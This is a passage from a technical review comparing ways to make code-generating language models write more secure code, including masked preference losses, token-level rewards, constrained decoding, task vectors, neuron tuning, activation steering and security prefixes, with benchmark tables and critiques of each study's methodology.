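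*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* tested SafeCoder on C and C++ tasks from another benchmark, CWEval. SafeCoder lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 28.9% to 19.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 25.0% to 23.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. But both models did better with SafeCoder on two benchmarks that measure only security, and Qwen's security rate on one of them rose from 75.9% to 87.2%.

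The second test may be unfair to SafeCoder because it apparently applied the method to models that had already been instruction-tuned, which is one of the cases SafeCoder's developers exclude. But the test's results repeat a pattern from the tests of SVEN's prefix, in which the security rate can rise a lot while the rate of working, secure code rises only a little or even falls.

SafeCoder also didn't improve security much on weaknesses outside its training set. Across 15 such scenarios, the security rate fell from 61.4% to 57.4% for StarCoder-1B and barely changed for CodeLlama-7B (49.3% to 50.4%) and Phi-2 (63.3% to 62.8%). Only Mistral-7B had a clear gain, from 57.7% to 67.4%. Training the whole model did not by itself make what it learned from the changed tokens apply more broadly. Tessa and colleagues included SafeCoder in their audit and found that unused code or small structural changes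 in a prompt could noticeably reduce security in the methods they tested.

### Localized Preference Optimization

SimPO, a method of preference training, compares the average token log-probability of a preferred answer with that of a rejected answer to the same request. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* adapts SimPO to security with Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which counts only the tokens that differ between the two answers. LPO also uses difflib to choose these tokens.

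Let y⁺ be the secure program and y⁻ the insecure one, with masks m⁺ and m⁻ and lengths |y⁺| and |y⁻|. All probabilities depend on the request and the preceding text. LPO first computes a score difference:

Δ = (β / |y⁺|) Σₜ m⁺ₜ log P(y⁺ₜ) − (β / |y⁻|) Σₜ m⁻ₜ log P(y⁻ₜ)

The loss is then

L_LPO = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σₜ (1 − m⁺ₜ) log P(y⁺ₜ)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term is a logistic loss that falls as Δ rises above a margin, γ. The second preserves ordinary behaviour by training the model to imitate the unchanged tokens of the secure program. Unlike a KL penalty, it uses the program itself as the target. The developers set β to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05.

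LPO trains on 9,489 synthetic pairs of Python programs, drawn from a slightly larger dataset that GPT-4o wrote and that covers 431 categories of weakness. Before LPO, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to write a short explanation of the possible weakness and its fix, followed by the secure program.

The next table compares LPO with SimPO, which trains on the same pairs but includes every token in its loss. "Insecure" is the share of valid programs generated from the SecurityEval prompts in which CodeQL or a second analyser, Bandit, found any security issue. The other columns give pass@1 on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval-X and MBXP.

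| Model | Insecure, SimPO | Insecure, LPO | HumanEval-X, SimPO | HumanEval-X, LPO | MBXP, SimPO | MBXP, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 28.8% | 20.9% | 50.6% | 51.3% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 32.9% | 15.6% | 37.0% | 37.2% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 14.7% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 45.7% | 42.1% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 32.0% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 47.2% | 44.9% |

LPO was much more secure on all four models. It also scored lower on MBXP every time, and much lower on HumanEval-X for Mistral.

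The developers' own test of localisation compares the first and last rows of this next table, for StarCoder2-7B:

| Version | Insecure | HumanEval-X pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the imitation term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| No localisation (SimPO) | 32.0% | 38.3% |

SimPO has no imitation term, so this comparison again changes two things at once. The middle row also lacks the term, which makes it a fairer match for SimPO. In that comparison, localisation cuts the insecure share from 32.0% to 8.0%, but pass@1 also falls by 11 points. The developers found that a model trained without the imitation term tends to write code that is incoherent or doesn't parse, and an analyser may find nothing wrong with such code.

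The loss formula suggests why this happens. Suppose both programs have 200 tokens, with ten marked in each, and the model gives each marked secure token a probability of 0.9 and each marked insecure token a probability of 0.01. Although the model already strongly prefers the secure tokens, Δ is only 2.25, well below the margin of 5.4, so the logistic term still pushes at 96% of its full strength. To reach the margin, the marked insecure tokens would need an average probability of about 1 in 50,000. Many of these tokens are ordinary code that happens to follow an insecure choice, and making them so unlikely could easily damage the model's output on other programs. SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss avoids this problem because it pushes less on a token as the token becomes less likely.

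It is also unclear why SimPO did so little. After ordinary fine-tuning alone, 31.6% of StarCoder2-7B's programs were insecure, compared with 32.0% after SimPO. Tokens before the first edit have the same probability in both programs, so they nearly cancel out in SimPO's comparison even without a mask. SimPO might have done better with different settings, in which case the table overstates the benefit of localisation.

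LPO generalised better than SafeCoder. When the developers removed every training pair for the weaknesses in two of the test sets, 16.6% of the programs StarCoder2 wrote on SecurityEval after LPO training were insecure, compared with 56.3% for the original model. But the masks may have had little to do with this result, because the remaining pairs covered a very wide range of weaknesses, many related to the ones removed, and the model also wrote an explanation before each program.

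Gains are more modest when security and correctness are tested together. Wang and colleagues trained LPO models on SVEN's 803 pairs as a step toward their own method. Before they applied any task vectors, secure-pass@1 rose by 20.2 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and by 3.6 to 6.0 points for four other models, but fell by 2.1 points for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Some of this change may come from the ordinary fine-tuning that preceded LPO.

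### Token-level rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own programs during training, so there is no human-written fix to compare them with. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* uses a much larger teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to choose the tokens. The method, SRCode, first fine-tunes a model to detect and repair vulnerabilities in C and C++. The model then writes programs, and the teacher lists the tokens that implement a defence, such as a bounds check. The reward for each token is

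rₜ = r_orig,ₜ + 0.2 × sₜ − v / L

where sₜ is 1 for a listed token and 0 for any other, and L is the length of the program in tokens. The first term comes from a separate reward model. The penalty v is zero if the teacher finds no vulnerability, and otherwise depends on the number of vulnerabilities and how severe they are.

The reward for secure code is therefore localised, but the penalty for vulnerable code is spread evenly over the whole program. The paper argues that many vulnerabilities come from missing code, such as an absent check, so no single token is responsible. SVEN and SafeCoder have the same difficulty with fixes that only add code.

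The balance between the two looks odd. The paper caps the penalty at 0.2. If this cap applies to v, one listed token cancels the largest possible penalty, and a model could gain from adding many checks to a program that is still vulnerable. The results show no obvious sign of this, and scores on ordinary programming problems stayed the same or rose slightly.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs on the CWEval tasks that were both correct and secure fell from 38.5% with the full method to 30.8% when the token-level rewards were removed. These percentages match 20 and 16 solved tasks out of 52, so the difference could be due to chance. Security rates on two other benchmarks also fell, from 88.7% to 83.9% and from 74.8% to 66.8%, which makes a real effect more likely.

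Even so, the improvement may come from having a strong teacher rather than from localisation, because removing the token-level rewards also removed the teacher's penalty and left only the separate reward model. A better control would have kept all of the teacher's judgements and spread the positive reward evenly over the program as well.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* does not use localisation. It rewards a whole program for being secure, and preserves ordinary behaviour by also rewarding length and syntax structure similar to those of the programs the model wrote before training. This discourages empty programs, which would otherwise earn the full security reward.

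Work on ordinary programming gives some support for localising rewards. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, run a failed program alongside a correct one, find where their behaviour first diverges, and update the model only on the tokens responsible for that divergence. This raised pass@1 by 3.1 points on HumanEval and 1.5 points on MBPP, another set of short problems, compared with spreading the same signal over the whole program. These gains are small, and they are in correctness, not security.

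### How strong is the case for localisation?

There is fairly strong evidence that masked losses still improve security, as measured by static analysers. Localised versions had better security scores than whole-program versions in both of SafeCoder's comparisons, on all four models trained with LPO, and in SRCode. SafeCoder provides the best evidence because its ordinary training data did not change. But none of these papers tested randomly placed masks either, so we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on marking the right tokens.

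An analysis of the trained weights has a similar problem, although it seems to offer more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on vulnerable code, then compared the changes in the weights. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave similarities of 0.33 to 0.77, probably because the two sets of programs are mostly identical. LPO gave −0.73 to 0.03, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its focus on security-relevant tokens. But their preference loss for vulnerable code is the secure one with its sign reversed, which would push the weights in opposite directions even without masks.

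There is less evidence that localisation produces more code that is both correct and secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared 66 techniques for improving the code generated by a current model, Gemma 4 31B. The security techniques far more often reduced the number of problems found by analysers than raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure.

Ignoring the shared tokens completely can also be harmful. *TD-DPO* (2026) trains a model for conversations about autism care to avoid sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), giving extra weight to the tokens that differ between a good and a bad answer. Setting the weight of the shared tokens to zero in the preference loss lowered the main score from 92.31 to 87.91 and made the answers longer and more repetitive. Dialogue differs from code, but LPO also needed a separate loss on the shared tokens to keep its programs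 working.

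## How do prefixes compare with other ways of steering, and can they be used on current models?

Prefixes can work on newer models, but in two 2026 tests they raised secure-pass@1 by only three to five points on average, and other methods usually did better. Prefixes are still among the least compute-intensive methods to train and the easiest to remove. Like almost all the other methods, they require access to the model's internals, so users of a hosted model can't attach one.

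### Constrained decoding

A prefix makes secure code more likely, whereas constrained decoding requires or forbids specific text. The constraints in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* are short phrases. One requires snprintf, a C function that limits how much it writes, instead of the unsafe sprintf. Another requires a bounds check, `if (i >= 0 && i < size)`, with the variable names taken from the prompt.

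The method enforces these phrases with a form of beam sampling. At each step, it extends several partial programs by sampling ordinary tokens, excluding any that might lead to a forbidden phrase. It also makes extra copies and adds the next token of a required phrase to each, however unlikely that token is. It then groups the candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain and keeps the most likely ones in each group, so that the forced copies aren't all dropped in favor of more likely code. If a finished program still lacks a required phrase, the method discards it and tries again, up to 100 times per prompt.

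These are the results for CodeGen-2.7B on the 91 prompts of CodeGuard+:

| Version | Pass@1 | Secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, beam sampling | 61.35% | 33.77% |
| Secure prefix, beam sampling | 55.24% | 36.30% |
| Original model, constrained beam sampling | 61.05% | 51.25% |
| Secure prefix, constrained beam sampling | 54.20% | 46.26% |

Constraints alone beat the prefix by 15 points, and adding the prefix to them made the result worse. The developers suspect this is because the prefix makes the model write fewer working programs, and their numbers support this. With constraints, about 84% of the working programs were secure without the prefix and 85% with it, so the prefix added almost no security to make up for the programs it broke.

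The comparison favours constraints, though, because the developers wrote them by hand for each prompt, knowing which weakness it was likely to trigger. The prefix was used without that information. In everyday use, someone would first have to notice the risk, and a programmer who knows to ask for snprintf has already solved much of the problem. The developers reply that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation to write the constraints.

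The prefix scored lower than constraints alone even on weaknesses it was trained on, so the untrained weaknesses in many of the prompts don't fully explain the gap. On the 33 prompts that cover its training weaknesses, the prefix scored 51%, while the published averages imply about 64% for constraints alone. On the other 58 prompts, the prefix scored 28% and constraints alone scored 44%.

Forcing text into a program can also damage it. For CodeLlama-34B, constraints raised secure-pass@1 from 49% to 61% but lowered pass@1 from 82% to 70%. Kadam notes that an independent study found indentation problems in most of the method's output for two models, and these had to be repaired before testing.

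### Decoding with a second model

CoSec, a 2024 method by Dong Li and colleagues, replaces the handwritten rules with a small model trained for security. It runs this model alongside the large one and uses the small model's output to reweight the large model's probabilities at every token. Nobody has to identify the risk in advance, but generating each token requires running both models.

Two later papers tested CoSec on newer code models, with similar results. In Wang and colleagues' work on task vectors, CoSec changed secure-pass@1 by between −5 and +3 points across six models. Huang and colleagues found changes of between −7 and +2 points across five. The score fell for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in both papers. CoSec also made generation take about twice as long in the first paper and 1.3 to 2.3 times as long in the second, a large slowdown for so little improvement.

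### Task vectors

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model to prefer secure code and another to prefer vulnerable code, which gives two vectors, τ_sec and τ_vul. They then compute new weights:

W = W_base + τ_sec − θ × τ_vul

The strength θ is 1.5 in the final method. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model, 0.53 in the secure copy and 0.48 in the vulnerable copy. The new weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 1.5 × (−0.02) = 0.56, which is further in the secure direction than the secure copy's 0.53. If both copies had moved to 0.53, the new weight would be 0.485, below where it started. The method therefore reverses whatever both copies learned, including useful things such as how to follow the prompt format. This is a good reason to derive the vectors from a preference loss on the changed tokens,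 which leaves the copies with less in common.

The vulnerable examples help considerably, as they do in SVEN's contrastive loss. Leaving out τ_vul lowered secure-pass@1 by 11 points on average. With both vectors, the average gain across the six models was about 17 points, compared with 4.5 for prefixes trained on the same 803 pairs. The prefix scored higher only on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, with 75.5% compared to 68.2%.

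The lead is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the formula and the value of θ by comparing scores on the same 17 scenarios they used for this test. That choice can't explain the whole result, since secure-pass@1 also rose by 2 to 39 points on all six models in 12 separate scenarios with weaknesses that weren't covered in training.

### Tuning selected neurons

In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) change only the parts of a model that seem most involved in judging security. They ask the model to label programs as secure or insecure, then measure how strongly the labelling error depends on each neuron (one output of a layer, computed by one row of its weight matrix). They select the top 50 neurons in each layer, freeze everything else, and fine-tune on secure programs, with groups of similar neurons sharing one update.

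GoodVibe trains 1.7 million parameters in CodeLlama-7B, compared with 4.9 million for LoRA. SVEN's two prefixes for CodeGen-2.7B are about as small, with 2.6 million. GoodVibe raised the share of CodeLlama's C++ programs rated safe from 6.1% to 86.6%, while LoRA raised it to only 52.6%. But LoRA did better on some newer models, including Gemma 3 12B, where it scored 96.9% and GoodVibe scored 87.7%.

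A small language model decides whether each program is safe, so these percentages are not security rates in SVEN's sense. Some of the prompts also seem to be requests for insecure code. One is for a function that uses strcpy, which doesn't check lengths, to copy a long string that should "cause a buffer overflow" into a ten-character buffer. The original model complies, while the tuned model adds a size check, which counts as an improvement even though it departs from the request. CodeLlama's starting score of 6.1% is therefore a poor measure of how it handles ordinary requests.

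### Steering activations

Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations, is easy to switch off by setting the vector's strength to zero. Unlike a prefix, the vector doesn't compete with the text for attention, so a long prompt doesn't dilute it in the same way. But in its simplest form, it adds the same vector at every token, whereas a prefix's effect depends on the current query. Kadam lists two security methods from 2026, SCS-Code and DuoSteer, that steer with the target model's own activations.

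Some evidence suggests that the middle layers would be a good place to steer. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to detect vulnerable code. In four of five models, the signal peaked before the final layer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the classifier's confidence fell from 0.89 at its peak to 0.33 at the final layer. However, detecting vulnerable code from a layer's activations does not guarantee that changing those activations will make the model's code more or less secure.

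Their own method, DeepGuard, reads the activations of the top four layers, without editing them, to estimate how risky a prompt is. It then raises or lowers the scores of individual tokens by a fixed amount throughout the program. The amounts come from counting which tokens appear in secure and vulnerable training programs. "Subprocess" gets +0.75, "os" gets −0.45 and "format" gets −1.

This crude list has a surprisingly large effect. On Seed-Coder-8B, secure-pass@1 was 61.8% for the original model, 80.7% with the full method and 61.5% with the list switched off, so the fine-tuning gave no gain by itself. At a temperature of 1, a change of −1 multiplies a token's odds by only 0.37. But the tests used a temperature of 0.1, and if the software applies the temperature after the change, the factor becomes about 1/22,000. The list also interferes with harmless code, lowering Seed-Coder's pass@1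 on HumanEval from 79.6% to 72.1%.

SCoDE, another 2026 method by some of the same researchers, applies a learned steering matrix at the model's output. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it raised secure-pass@1 by 7 to 10 points on three models and lowered it by 1 to 4 points on the other three.

### Access, cost and switching off

| Method | What it changes | Access needed | Security data | Extra cost per program | How to switch it off |
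|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security prefix | Attention memory | Keys and values in every layer | 803 pairs | Small, but measurements disagree | Unload the prefix |
| Constrained decoding | Choice of tokens | Next-token probabilities | Handwritten phrases | Parallel drafts and retries | Remove the constraints |
| CoSec | Next-token probabilities | Next-token probabilities | Training data for the small model | Roughly double the time | Stop the small model |
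| Task vectors | Weights | All weights | 803 pairs | None | Restore the old weights |
| GoodVibe | Selected weights | All weights | Up to 4,656 pairs | None | Restore the old weights |
| Activation steering | Internal activations | Activations while running | Usually contrasting examples | Small | Set the strength to zero |

Most of these methods train quickly. On one type of Nvidia GPU, Wang and colleagues needed 0.3 to 0.7 hours for a prefix and 0.7 to 1.8 hours for task vectors. SafeCoder, which also trains on tens of thousands of ordinary examples, took 7 to 17 hours.

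They also found that a prefix increased the time to generate 20 tokens by 14–24%. Huang and colleagues measured changes ranging from a 3% decrease to a 10% increase. Any fixed time spent loading the prefix would be a large share of the total for only 20 tokens, so the percentage increase may be smaller for whole programs.

Security steering often makes a model's code less likely to work, so it is useful to be able to switch it off. A server could load the secure prefix for a request to build a login page and leave it out for a request to sort a list, using one copy of the model for both. Task vectors and GoodVibe change the model's weights, so the server would need a second set of weights or a removable adapter to do the same.

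### Prefixes on newer models

The two papers that tested CoSec also trained new prefixes. Both used the same CodeGuard+ scenarios, a temperature of 0.1 and 100 programs per scenario. The table gives secure-pass@1 before and after adding the secure prefix:

| Model | DeepGuard paper | Task-vector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% → 70.5% | 66.5% → 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% → 61.1% | 60.0% → 64.0% |
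| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% → 61.0% | 57.6% → 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% → 68.1% | 66.1% → 75.5% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% → 74.2% | not tested |
| StarCoder2-3B | not tested | 61.2% → 69.4% |
| StarCoder2-7B | not tested | 58.2% → 62.4% |

For the four models tested in both papers, each model's scores without a prefix differ by at most about 3 points between the papers. The effect of adding a prefix differs by up to 12 points, and for three of the models it is positive in one paper and negative in the other. The most likely cause is a difference in how the two teams trained their prefixes. He and Vechev needed different KL weights for different models, and they published no settings for any of these models. A prefix for a new model will therefore probably need tuning, and it may not help.

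The largest gain in the first column, 12 points, was on Seed-Coder-8B, a 2025 model and the newest in either paper. But instructing that model to write secure code gave a score of 74.5%, slightly higher than with the prefix. On CodeGen, a comment asking for secure code had no effect. Newer models follow instructions much better, which removes part of the reason for using learned vectors. Instructions aren't reliable either, since the same instruction baseline lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's score by 7 points.

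The DeepGuard paper provides a second comparison between prefixes and constrained decoding. Constrained decoding did better on four of the five models, by 1 to 15 points, but the prefix did better on Seed-Coder, by 10 points.

The task-vector paper reports better results on weaknesses the prefix wasn't trained on. The prefix raised secure-pass@1 on all six models, by 1 to 22 points. This is a fairly easy test of generalisation, because half of the 12 scenarios involve buffer overflows or unsafe loading of data, where He and Vechev's prefix had already shown some benefit.

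All of these models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks are short functions. The results don't show how a prefix would perform in a large current model that works through a whole repository.

### What current models gain from training

Kadam's tests, published in October 2026, include three versions of Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, trained by changing its weights instead of learning a prefix. One was fine-tuned with LoRA on programs that passed their tests and had no analyser findings. The second was trained to prefer programs with fewer findings, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for programs that passed their tests without findings.

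Each trained version wrote four programs per task, and the software picked one by checking the public tests and counting analyser findings. The fair comparison is therefore with the original model when it also gets four attempts:

| Version of Gemma 4 31B | Working and secure, CWEval | Working and secure, BaxBench | Python programs with a security finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 49.5% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
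| Original, best of four | 55.4% | 40.1% | 35.6% |
| LoRA fine-tuning, best of four | 53.7% | 36.7% | 32.1% |
| Preference training, best of four | 54.8% | 39.4% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 56.2% | 38.2% | 27.7% |

Training reduced the number of analyser findings but did not clearly produce more code that both worked and was secure than choosing the best of four ordinary attempts. In the wider comparison of 66 techniques on this model, only one beat best-of-n selection on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as expected by chance. This training targeted general code quality as well as security, so a method aimed only at security might do better. Any new prefix should still have to beat best-of-four selection, which requires no training or access to the model's internals.

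Access to model weights is a smaller obstacle than it was. In Kadam's tests on repository-level programming, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 solved 72% of the tasks on a single attempt, compared with 75% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. A company that runs such a model on its own servers could train a prefix for it.

Users of closed models can work only with prompts and outputs. They can, for example, run an analyser on the generated code and return the findings to the model for correction. With Claude Opus 5.5, this cut the share of Python programs with a security finding from 43% to 14%. The share of BaxBench programs that both worked and were secure rose only from 58.5% to 61.5%, so most of the improvement was again in the measure that the method optimises, here the analyser's findings.

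*MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four prompted roles: a planner, a security adviser, a coder and a reviewer. Each role receives short documents from the others instead of the full conversation. On BaxBench, the share of working and secure programs rose from 42% to 61% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 52% for GPT-5.1. The extra model calls may explain part of this gain, but probably not all of it, because on CWEval one run of the system with GPT-4o succeeded 67% of the time, while three direct attempts included at least one success only 53% of the time. The CWEval tasks used to measure cost took about 28 seconds and cost roughly four cents each.

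### Can steering guarantee security?

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* raises the more basic objection that methods which only change probabilities can't guarantee secure code. Small risks also add up, since an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program involves 20 security-relevant choices and the model makes each one safely 99% of the time, about 18% of such programs will contain at least one flaw.

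Constrained decoding enforces its rules strictly, but it can guarantee only that a phrase appears. A null check, for example, gives no protection if it comes after the code has used the pointer. With constraints, CodeGen's security rate was still only 79%, with prompts scored as zero if no program met the constraints.

The usual reply is that imperfect steering still helps because it leaves fewer flaws for later checks to find. If a later review caught 70% of CodeGen's insecure programs on CodeGuard+, the insecure share of its working programs would fall from 48% to about 14% without the prefix, and from 32% to about 10% with it.

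This reply assumes that the prefix prevents flaws that the review would miss. If it prevents only flaws that the review would have caught, about 14% of the working programs are still insecure with or without the prefix, and the prefix only reduces repair work. Some overlap is likely, because He and Vechev chose weaknesses that an automated tool can detect. Measuring the overlap would require looking for the flaws that remain after the review, by hand or by attacking the programs. A CodeQL score can't measure it if CodeQL is also used for the review.
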